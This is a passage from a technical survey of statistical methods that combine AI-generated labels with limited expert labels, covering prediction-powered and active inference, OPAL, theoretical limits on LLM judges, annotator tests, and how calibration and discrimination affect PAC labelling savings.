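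They also wrote that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This is true only in the limit of many expert labels, because they have to estimate the best weight from the same few labels they are trying to supplement. For normally distributed data and a very large unlabelled set, Mani and colleagues show that the tuned estimate beats $m$ expert labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.045 for 500.

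If the predictions are pure noise and the group uses one half of the sample to set the weight for the other, the variance rises by only 11% with 20 labels and 0.4% with 500. A bigger worry is that the intervals can miss the true average too often. On AlphaFold data, where the correlation was 0.81, intervals that used the same 20 labels to set the weight and compute the estimate contained the true average only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from expert labels alone. Both problems are minor with a few hundred labels.

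### Choosing which articles the expert sees

So far the model's uncertainty scores have played no part. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use them to decide which articles to send to the expert. Article $i$ goes to the expert with probability $\pi_i$, which is higher when the model is less sure, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{Y}_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\hat{Y}_i)\right)$$

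where $\xi_i$ is 1 if the expert labels the article and 0 if not. Dividing by $\pi_i$, as in the weighted version of the PAC audit, is called inverse-probability weighting, and it keeps the estimate unbiased. The individual terms are no use as labels, though. If the model wrongly calls an article left-leaning and the expert has a 5% chance of seeing it, the article contributes $1-20=-19$ to the sum when the expert sees it and 1 when not.

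Each article adds its expected squared error, divided by $\pi_i$, to the variance. For a fixed budget, the best probabilities are therefore proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, which for a yes-or-no label is the square root of the chance of a mistake. If the left-or-not mistakes fall across the five uncertainty bands in the same proportions as before, a budget of 500 labels would be split like this:

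| Band | Expert labels out of 2,000 articles |
|---|---|
| 1 (least uncertain) | 24 |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 83 |
| 4 | 131 |
| 5 (most uncertain) | 214 |

This reduces the variance of the correction by about a third compared with a uniform sample. A PAC threshold would send the expert the entire fifth band, but here the expert checks only about a tenth of it. The expert also checks a few of the most confident labels, because the correction could not otherwise account for mistakes among them.

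In practice nobody knows the chance of a mistake, and an overconfident model causes the same problem as in a weighted PAC audit, where one unexpected mistake can count many times over. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing their sampling probabilities with uniform ones. With an equal mix in the example, every article has at least a 2.5% chance of being sampled, so no mistake counts more than 40 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also estimates how good the scores are and moves towards uniform sampling when they are poor. When the scores are good, the savings can be large. One of Zrnic and Candès's experiments saved over 80% of the labels that an estimate without a model would have needed.

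### Using a language model's stated confidence

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models and calls it confidence-driven inference. GPT-4o labels each text, then gives the probability that its label is correct. As human labels come in, a small model learns to predict GPT-4o's error from that probability, and the predicted errors determine how likely each later text is to be sampled for human labelling. A tuning weight limits the error caused by inaccurate GPT-4o labels.

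They tried this on five quantities, including the shares of left- and right-leaning articles in 2,000 texts from the AllSides collection. The table shows the results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels without a model. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% interval based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the value computed from all the human labels.

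| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, uniform sample and no tuning | Uncorrected intervals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "our" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Effect of words like "expert" on global-warming stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

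The uncorrected labels did worst on global warming, where the estimate was in the wrong direction. The intervals from both corrected methods contained the true value about 90% of the time or more.

The confidence-driven method has both better sampling and a tuned weight, so the gap between the two columns of gains combines the effects of both improvements. On the politeness tasks, tuning alone should have brought the negative gains up to around zero. On political leaning, where neither gain was negative, the two improvements together added 9 points in one case and 3 in the other. That fits the PAC labelling results, where GPT-4o's confidence was nearly useless on the same kind of articles. The predictions themselves still helped, because a model that is wrong on more than a third of the articles can make an estimate noticeably more precise, even though it saves very little when every label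 has to be right.

According to Gligorić and colleagues, the uniform, untuned method in the table is the one studied in 2023 as design-based supervised learning by Egami, Hinck and colleagues, whose paper was for social scientists who use language models to code documents and then run a regression on the codes. The "design" is the sampling plan. The researcher chooses at random which documents an expert will code, so every document's chance of selection is known, and the correction is valid without any assumption about where the model goes wrong. This rules out the common shortcut of correcting the model with documents someone happens to have coded already. If those were the easy ones, or the ones in English, the correction would be wrong for the rest.

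### Spending the label budget with OPAL

Sampling in proportion to uncertainty is best for estimating a single average. Many studies compare two groups, so they also have to divide the expert's time between the groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) adapts the sampling to the quantity being estimated. OPAL, short for Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels, works out how much each item would add to the variance of that estimate. It then fits a smooth curve that turns uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance for the budget. The smoothness stops a few outlying scores from producing extreme probabilities.

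The main example for OPAL is the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between older and younger patients, estimated from 19,596 chest X-rays. The odds were nearly four times as high in patients aged 40 and over. With expert labels for 10% to 20% of the X-rays, OPAL was as precise as a random sample nearly three times as large, and it beat both uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to uncertainty.

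Much of that gain may come from how the labels were split between age groups rather than from the AI's predictions. Only 21% of the patients were under 40, and relatively few of those had the condition, so most of the uncertainty in the odds ratio comes from the younger group. Based on the counts Ma and Candès give, a sample that took 58% of its labels from younger patients and used no predictions would be as precise as a purely random sample about 1.9 times as large. The comparison methods sampled each group roughly in proportion to its size. Ma and Candès acknowledge that a different split could have improved the uncertainty-based method, though the user would have had to choose it in advance. OPAL has the advantage of finding a good split by itself, but the "nearly three times" figure doesn't measure the value of the predictions alone.

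The results on other data are more mixed:

- For a subtype of breast cancer in Black and white women, the classifier was about 80% accurate but missed many cases in the smaller group. Sampling in proportion to uncertainty gave roughly the precision of the expert labels alone. OPAL still gained, mostly at larger budgets.
- On the global-warming headlines, OPAL with a sampling plan fixed at the start did better than uncertainty-based sampling that updated its plan as labels arrived.
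- On protein data with AlphaFold predictions, every method that used the predictions at least doubled the effective number of labels, and OPAL was only a little ahead. The groups there were more evenly balanced.

In a simulation with unequal groups, the benefit of using predictions depended heavily on the accuracy of the uncertainty scores. With 2,000 expert labels and the true uncertainties, OPAL's estimate was as accurate as one from 3,500 expert labels alone. With estimated uncertainties, that figure fell to 2,750, and the other two prediction-based methods did worse than expert labels alone.

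### Why a weak judge can at best halve the cost

Developers would like to use this correction to score new AI models. A judge model marks thousands of answers, experts mark a few hundred of them, and the difference between the experts' marks and the judge's is used to correct the judge's score. The correction is needed because an uncorrected judge can rank models backwards. If a weaker model's answers serve as the answer key, a better model loses a point whenever it is right and the key is wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for two-way classification, if every candidate gets right everything the judge does and more, the judge ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of their true order.

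They also object to letting the judge abstain, as in *Trust or Escalate*. If the judge abstains more often on some models' answers than on others', the abstentions themselves bias a score based on the remaining verdicts.

Their main result concerns how much the correction can save. From the variance formula above, with unlimited predictions, a prediction-powered estimate is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

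times its number of expert labels. For right-or-wrong scores and random sampling, Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased estimate does better. They then show that if the judge agrees with the expert no more often than the evaluated model is right (and at least half the time), $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The estimate is then worth at most twice its expert labels, even if the judge marks a billion answers.

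Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's marks are wrong on 100 of the 1,000. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and another 100 right ones. Half of its flags are then false, and only experts can establish that fraction. The squared correlation is 0.44, so each expert label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and wrongly flags 50 right ones, the squared correlation falls to 0.20 and each expert label is worth only 1.25. The judge agrees with the expert 90% of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate is a poor guide to how many expert labels the judge saves.

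The theorem applies to any share that a researcher estimates from yes-or-no labels, whether or not a language model is involved. If the cheap labels are wrong at least as often as the rarer answer occurs, the gain is at most twofold. This makes it hard to save much expert labelling when counting something rare. If 3% of articles contain a threat and the model mislabels 4%, the expert still has to label at least half as many articles as they would without the model. The limit did not apply to the left-leaning articles because they make up about a third of the dataset and the model was wrong on only a tenth.

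In experiments on MMLU, the gain stayed below two except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain never reached two. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for that case. Those models are now old, but the problem remains with better judges because the models that developers most want to evaluate also improve.

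The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the evaluated model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a quarter as many, by up to eight. A judge can be this much more accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

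The theorem also doesn't cover sampling more of the flagged answers, because it assumes that every answer is equally likely to reach the expert. If the developer knew in advance that the judge misses nothing, as in the best case above, the expert could look only at flagged answers and each label would be worth nine. With 50 misses and 50 false flags, the best division of labels between flagged and unflagged answers raises the value of each from 1.25 to only 1.37. Dorner and colleagues also found that when they divided the data into groups before sampling, the judge rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

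In later work, Mani and colleagues treat the limit as optimistic, because it assumes that the user knows the best tuning weight. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. If those rates were known from another source, the theorem would not apply, because it assumes that the expert labels are the only source of information about the judge. In the example where the judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers, a developer who knows that it fails every wrong answer and one in nine right ones can calculate that the model's score is 90%, without new expert labels. If the developer instead believes that the judge fails every wrong answer but only one in twenty right ones, the same 800 passes give a score of 84%. The developer can do without new labels only by relying on the assumed rates, so an error in those rates produces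 an error in the score.

### One number or a reusable dataset

In the five-band example, PAC labelling with 500 draws needs about 3,070 expert labels to certify an error of 5%, while the prediction-powered estimate used 500. The prediction-powered estimate also gives a better answer for somebody who wants only the share of left-leaning articles.

To see why, suppose that exactly 3,500 of the 10,000 articles lean left, and that the PAC-labelled dataset contains the full 500 wrong labels it is allowed. The share in the dataset then depends on which way those labels are wrong:

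| The 500 wrong labels | Labelled left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All mark other articles as left | 4,000 | 40.0% |
| Same mix as the model's mistakes overall | 3,736 | 37.4% |
| 250 in each direction | 3,500 | 35.0% |
| All mark left articles as something else | 3,000 | 30.0% |

The second row uses the proportions from the expert's sample, in which the model wrongly labelled articles left-leaning four times as often as it missed left-leaning articles. Even with ten million articles, the labels could meet the same 5% error target and still give an estimate that is off by five percentage points, whereas a prediction-powered interval keeps narrowing as the expert labels more articles.

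The interval applies only to the question the group asked. Nobody can use it to find the left-leaning articles, train a classifier on them or check a surprising result by reading the texts. A uniform sample of 500 can correct other estimates too, but it may contain too few articles for some of them. An outlet that published 3% of the articles would have about 15 in the sample. A sample that OPAL has optimised for one comparison may work poorly for another. Everyone who uses the predicted labels also has to apply the correction every time, whereas users of a PAC-labelled dataset don't.

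A group that pays for PAC labelling can also compute the prediction-powered interval at no extra cost, because the 500 draws in its audit are already a uniform random sample with expert labels. Colleagues can compute intervals for their own questions too if the group publishes the model's original labels and a record of the audit draws with the finished dataset.

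## The case for testing the AI labeller and then relying on it

A group that wants 10,000 articles labelled may have no expert to label the articles the model is uncertain about, only crowd workers or students, who also make mistakes. If the model's labels are as good as theirs, paying them to relabel thousands of articles would cost a lot and improve little. Many researchers therefore compare a model's labels with people's on a small sample and, if the model does well, use all its labels without a statistical guarantee for the dataset.

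In the five-band example, such a check might take 300 human labels (three people on 100 articles), while PAC labelling needs about 3,070 expert labels. But almost all of the model's 12.7% error would remain in the dataset. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how accurate human labels would have been.

### Comparisons with crowd workers

The best-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). GPT-3.5 and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, received the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles. On average, the model matched the labels of trained research assistants about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd price.

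These accuracy figures cover only the texts on which two research assistants agreed, which was about 79% of them. The excluded texts, roughly a fifth, were probably the hardest. Even on the rest, GPT-3.5 was right only 59% of the time when labelling tweets from 2023 as relevant or not. It gave the same label in 91% to 97% of repeated runs, while two crowd workers agreed on 56% of texts. But this consistency doesn't show that its labels were correct, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

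Newer models do about as well as careful people working from the same instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares three PhD students with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks, each from a different political science study. The students and models labelled 100 texts per task. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, they averaged 0.61 with one another, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 with one another, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The paper also tested 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each and agreed with the students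 less than the models did.

The students had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. However, when the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more.

Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) studied how useful labels are for training in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Crowd workers, students, an expert and Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, they recorded which aspects of the restaurant a sentence praised or criticised. In the harder task, they also marked the exact phrase. The researchers trained a small language model on each set of labels and tested it on 924 sentences labelled by two experts.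 The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when labels are missed or wrongly added.

| Source of training labels | F1, easier task | F1, harder task | Agreement within the source, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 | 32.4 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.9 | 66.2 | 90.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 | one person only |

On the easier task, the source of the labels hardly mattered. On the harder one, the expert's labels were best. Gemma's were only slightly better than the crowd's, even though its repeated runs agreed with one another far more than people did. With another training method, Gemma's labels beat the students' by almost four points, so the ranking of Gemma and the students is uncertain.

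Models still do worse than people on some tasks. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites work by Kunjar and colleagues in which models consistently performed worse than human coders at frame analysis, the study of how a text presents an issue.

### The price and quality of human labels

Crowd labels can cost much more than their advertised price. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and models decide whether "they" is singular or plural. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers but still paid everyone, so the price of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

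Some of these workers may already be using AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms. It flagged 83.7% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk as using language models, but only 8% of 50 on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. These percentages may not apply to labelling, which is a different task from answering a survey. But if workers copy their labels from a model, the group is paying human prices for AI labels, and comparing a model with these workers would partly mean comparing one model with another.

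How much money an AI labeller saves depends on the model. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41 for three crowd workers to label one sentence. They estimate at most $0.0025 per sentence for an open model on rented or owned hardware, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. These prices exclude the work of designing and checking the prompts, which currently takes an interdisciplinary team, according to *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*.

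### The alternative annotator test

If a model agrees with people on 70% of articles, that could be excellent or poor, depending on how often people agree with one another. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues accounts for this by having the model and at least three people label the same small random sample.

The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out. Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The null and alternative hypotheses are

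$$H_0:\ \rho_{\text{model}} \le \rho_{\text{person}} - \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ \rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ gives the model some credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model beats a person if a paired t-test rejects $H_0$. It passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the people, which means two out of three.

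In a sample of 100 articles, for example, the person left out might be closer to the others on 15 and the model closer on 10, with ties on the rest. Then $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is 0.90 and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is 0.85, a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. This difference is three standard errors below a tolerance of 0.2, so the model wins at that tolerance even though the person was closer more often. The model doesn't win with a tolerance of 0.1, because the difference is only one standard error below it.

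The test's result therefore depends heavily on the tolerance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, almost every model failed on almost every dataset with a tolerance below 0.05, and almost every one passed above 0.3. They also suggest the largest tolerance when the human labellers are experts, because expert labels cost the most. A group that cares more about mistakes than about cost should choose a smaller tolerance.

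### What passing does and does not show

A pass is evidence that the model fits the group's labels about as well as a typical member does, within the tolerance. It doesn't bound the model's error. In one of the paper's datasets, crowd workers sorted the relationship between two words into 16 categories, and pairs of workers agreed 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed there although it matched the majority vote on 38% of items, so a group that treated the majority vote as the expert label would find an error of 62% in GPT-4o's labels. On another dataset, where experts compared chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items and failed.

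A model can also pass the test by giving the most common answer. People who rated summaries for consistency with the original text gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, passed on this task because it gave the top score about as often. Across all four qualities that people rated, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

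Careless annotators make the test even easier for the model to pass, so researchers should report how well the annotators agreed with each other. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training frontier models, advises developers to recruit experts by sub-specialty when checking AI judges. The experts should label some items independently, settle their differences and revise the guidelines before starting on the full sample. These steps raise the standard the model has to meet.

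The newer test, by Omar and colleagues, allows different people to label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement grows by no more than about 10%. They checked the test on a set of small photographs with known answers, where people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can tell better labellers from worse ones. But neither test can detect mistakes that the people and the model share.

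### Labelling at a scale that experts can't match

For very large datasets, PAC labelling may still need more expert labels than anyone can buy. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) cites a project that used language models to find negative campaigning in 18 million tweets from 19 countries. Experts would have to label 15.5 million of those tweets at the 13.8% saving that PAC labelling achieved with GPT-4o on political leaning, and 1.8 million even at a 90% saving.

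Developers also use AI labels to score AI systems. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a tool that extracts information from clinical trial plans. The developers wanted to measure its accuracy, but complete and accurate reference labels were hard to produce at the scale they needed. So they combined labels from people and AI, and had a separate language model adjudicate. Human experts reviewed the low-confidence decisions and a random sample as a quality check.

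This procedure is close to PAC labelling, but to certify the labels, the developers would have to set the confidence cutoff using an upper confidence bound computed from the random sample.

### Testing again for every task

The main objection to relying on a tested model is that its accuracy can vary a lot between tasks. In March 2023, ElHammamy announced in *Accelerate labelling with GPT models in Language Cognitive Services* that Microsoft's customers could label documents automatically with GPT models. According to Huang and colleagues, *Automatic Data Labeling Using Large Language Models* (Ramanathan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reported accuracies from 48% to 94% for automatic labelling on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. At those accuracies, a set of 10,000 articles would have between 600 and 5,200 wrong labels.

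Those models are old, but the differences between tasks remain. In the November 2026 tests by Omar and colleagues, the most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with its best prompt. With the default prompt, every model that labelled restaurant reviews passed, but none passed at judging persuasiveness.

Supporters of this approach reply that researchers should test the model again for each task. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features* (2024) quotes earlier advice on "the necessity to validate on a task-by-task basis", using a small set of texts experts have labelled. The researchers who gave that advice adjust their approach until the model does well enough on those texts. The final score should come from new texts, because the adjustments may have suited the old ones by chance.

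Those fresh texts can serve as an audit sample if the group draws them at random from the articles it wants to label. Suppose three people label 100 such articles for the alternative annotator test, and the model disagrees with the majority on 12. If the majority vote is treated as the expert label, the exact binomial upper bound on the model's error rate is about 19%, with 95% confidence. If the model disagreed with the majority on none of the 100, the group could certify the whole dataset at a 5% target without more labels.

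The sample also needs about as many labels as a PAC audit. Three labels on each of 100 articles show how much people disagree, which a PAC audit doesn't measure. If one trusted expert labelled 300 articles instead, the group could run PAC labelling, which saves 69% of the expert labels in the five-band example.

Retesting for each dataset therefore gives up most of the savings on the check itself. The group still avoids paying an expert to label the articles above the threshold, which are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. With a PAC audit of 500 draws, these articles account for 2,717 of the 3,070 expert labels in the example.

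## How much a model's uncertainty reveals about its errors

PAC labelling uses the uncertainty scores only to rank the articles. A poor ranking doesn't affect the guarantee, but it reduces the saving. In the five-band example, useless scores would cut the saving from about 69% to about 27%.

Huang and colleagues saw the same effect with Conformal Labeling, which also uses only the order of the scores. They labelled ImageNet with ResNet-34 at a 5% error target and tried different uncertainty scores. The method kept 64% of the correct labels when the score was one minus the largest probability, and 12% when it was the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The error among the kept labels was 5.0% with the first score and 4.9% with the second.

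### Calibration and discrimination

A score is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the observed accuracy, so that 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups labels into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size.

Discrimination is an uncertainty score's ability to rank wrong labels above right ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

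A threshold method needs discrimination and can do without calibration. Suppose a model labels 1,000 articles and states only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Articles | Wrong labels | Confidence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 95% | 300 | 30 | 90% |
| 90% | 200 | 80 | 60% |

The model is overconfident, with a calibration error of 8 percentage points. Rescaling the confidence as in the last column reduces the calibration error to zero but leaves the articles in the same order. With a 5% target and the ideal threshold, the model labels the first two rows, which contain 40 mistakes, and the expert labels the last 200 articles. The saving is 80% both before and after rescaling.

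Calibration does matter to a group that skips the audit and uses a fixed cutoff. A rule that accepts every label with at least 95% confidence would accept 800 of these labels before rescaling and 500 afterwards.

If the model instead gave every article a confidence of 88%, its overall accuracy, its calibration would be perfect, but AUROC would fall from 0.82 to 0.5 and no threshold could separate the articles. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same example as a reason to report AUROC alongside calibration error.

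Many papers report the Brier score, which mixes the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. If $w_b$ is the share of labels in bin $b$, $c_b$ their confidence, $a_b$ their accuracy and $a$ the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(a_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + a(1-a)$$

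Resolution is zero when every bin has the same accuracy, and it grows as the score separates right labels from wrong ones. The original scores in the example have almost the same Brier score (0.104) as the constant 88% (0.106), but they save 80% of the expert labels and the constant saves none. Resolution divided by $a(1-a)$ is a better guide because it measures the share of the variation in correctness that the score explains. This share is 20% for the original scores, 20% after rescaling and zero for the constant.

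Papers use terms differently. For example, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ability to rank, so a model with "good calibration" in that sense may still be badly overconfident.

### The best possible score

Huang and colleagues prove that for large samples, the best score for Conformal Labeling is the probability that the label is wrong, given what the group knows about the item. This score also suits PAC labelling with zero-one loss, because each article left to the model saves one expert label and uses up, on average, an amount of the permitted error equal to the probability that the model's label is wrong. To leave as many articles as possible to the model, the group should start with those whose labels are least likely to be wrong. With squared loss, the group should use the expected squared error instead.

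Any score that puts the articles in the same order works equally well. The group never has the true probability, only a classifier's estimate of it. The best score also depends on the information used to compute it. A score based on an article's text and outlet can be better than the best score based on the text alone.

### Recognising a useless score

If the uncertainty scores are uninformative, the saving can't exceed the target error divided by the model's error rate. A saving far above this limit, as on ImageNet, therefore shows that the scores are informative. On ImageNet v2, a newer set of photographs in the same categories, Candès and colleagues saved 39.1%, against a limit of 14.2%. On political leaning and misinformation, the savings were near or below the limit. This doesn't show whether the scores are informative, because the limit doesn't account for the labels used in the audit.

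The fixed cutoffs that Candès and colleagues tested show more directly how the model's uncertainty relates to its errors, because they involve no audit. The savings and errors at cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10 are enough to calculate how often the model was wrong at three levels of confidence. The last column gives the ideal saving estimated from these rates, assuming that mistakes are spread evenly within each level.

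| Task | Wrong when confidence is above 95% | Wrong at 90–95% | Wrong at 90% or below | Ideal saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 13% | 20% | 42% | 23% |
| Global warming | 3% | 25% | 39% | 42% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 15% | 23% | 36% |
| ImageNet | 4% | 15% | 47% | 64% |

GPT-4o's stated confidence was therefore informative on all three text tasks, but it didn't single out many safe labels. On political leaning, GPT-4o gave 82% of the articles a confidence of 90% or less, and its error rate on those articles was only slightly above its overall rate of 38%. ResNet-152, by contrast, labelled 53% of the ImageNet photographs with a confidence above 95%.

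The reported savings on the text tasks are 9 to 18 points below the ideal ones, mostly because of the audit and its safety margin. On the political leaning and misinformation tasks, this gap cancels all or most of the benefit of using GPT-4o's confidence. More of the benefit would remain on a much larger dataset.

### Correcting the scores group by group

Rescaling all the scores in the same way keeps the articles in the same order, but correcting different kinds of articles by different amounts can change it. Suppose 10,000 articles are half opinion pieces and half wire reports. The model's confidence is 90% on every opinion piece, and it mislabels 30% of them. Its confidence is 80% on every wire report, and it mislabels 2% of them.

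The stated confidence puts the opinion pieces first. If the group breaks ties at random before the audit, an ideal threshold lets the model label about 1,667 opinion pieces before it reaches the 500 mistakes that a 5% target allows. With the corrected uncertainties of 0.30 for opinion pieces and 0.02 for wire reports, the wire reports come first. The model can then label all 5,000 wire reports with 100 mistakes and about 1,333 opinion pieces with the other 400, which raises the saving from 17% to 63%.

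Candès and colleagues make such corrections with multicalibration, an algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues published in 2018. The user starts with a small set of expert-labelled articles and divides the uncertainty scale into bins. Each combination of a group and a bin forms a cell, such as wire reports with scores between 0 and 0.33. For each cell $C$, the algorithm computes

$$\Delta_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\left(\mathbf{1}\{\hat{Y}_i \ne Y_i\} - U_i\right)$$

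For each cell $C$, the algorithm computes $\Delta_C$, the share of wrong labels minus the average uncertainty score. If this difference is larger than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm adds $\Delta_C$ to every score in the cell. Groups may overlap, since a wire report can also be an article about the economy, and a correction can move scores into another bin. Correcting one cell can therefore increase the difference in another, so the algorithm repeats the process until every cell is within the tolerance. The user then applies the same corrections to the rest of the dataset.

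In the experiment, GPT-4o sorted the news articles into five clusters by how liberal or conservative the outlet was. The five clusters and three bins made 15 cells. The correction raised the saving on political leaning from 13.7% to 16.7%, and 95% of the runs had an error of at most 4.2%. Over 1,000 runs, an average gain of three points is not due to chance, but the saving varied between runs by about as much as that.

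Better groups would probably have saved more expert labels. In the collection of Baly and colleagues, an article's label nearly always matches its outlet's, so GPT-4o is probably wrong when it labels an article from a conservative outlet "left". Grouping articles by both the outlet's leaning and the predicted label could isolate these errors, which the five clusters alone can't do. But more groups require more expert labels. With 20 labels in a group and a true error rate of 30%, the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

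As with the router, the labels used to correct the scores can't also serve as the audit sample. For example, suppose a model mislabels 12.7% of 10,000 articles, and the research group splits the articles at random into 500 sets of 20. The group audits one article in each set and finds about 64 mistakes. It then raises the uncertainty scores in the sets where it found a mistake and lowers the scores in the other sets.

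The other 436 sets now contain no audited mistakes, so the same audit would certify all their labels. But the sets are random and unrelated to where the mistakes are. About 1,050 of the unaudited labels in those sets would be wrong, more than twice the number a 5% target allows. A fresh audit sample, drawn after the group has fixed the scores, would expose the problem. A group that tries several scores and picks the one that saves the most also needs a fresh audit sample, drawn after it has made its choice.

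The extra labels needn't add much to the expert's work when the saving is low. At a saving of 17%, the expert would have labelled about five in six of those articles anyway.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Zeng and colleagues ran PAC labelling with two kinds of uncertainty score. The first was one minus the average probability of the tokens in the answer. For the second, they asked the model ten times how likely its answer was to be correct and averaged the replies. The table shows the token savings, not counting the audit, compared with having a person answer every question.

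| Benchmark | Fast model, token probabilities | Fast model, stated confidence | Reasoning model, token probabilities | Reasoning model, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 49.0% | 37.6% | 40.7% | −6.0% |
| MATH-500 | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.2% | 16.6% |
| MATH-L5 | 63.0% | 67.6% | 43.5% | 21.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 43.8% | 1.1% | 45.4% | −22.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 62.1% | 30.5% | 75.3% | 50.0% |

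Token probabilities saved more in nine of the ten comparisons. The gap was especially wide for the reasoning model. (On HumanEval+, the researchers couldn't extract a stated confidence from that model, so the fast model rated its programs instead.)

The fast model's result on ZebraLogic is a real example of good calibration with poor discrimination. Of the four benchmarks on which the paper compares calibration, ZebraLogic was the only one where the stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the token probabilities. Yet using the stated confidence saved almost no human labelling. The average error was 1.3% against a target of 5%, so people answered many questions the model would have got right.

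When token probabilities are averaged over a long solution, one doubtful step hardly changes the result, because most of the text is routine. Huang and colleagues therefore average the uncertainty over overlapping stretches of up to 50 tokens and use only the most uncertain tenth of those stretches.

### Asking the same question several times

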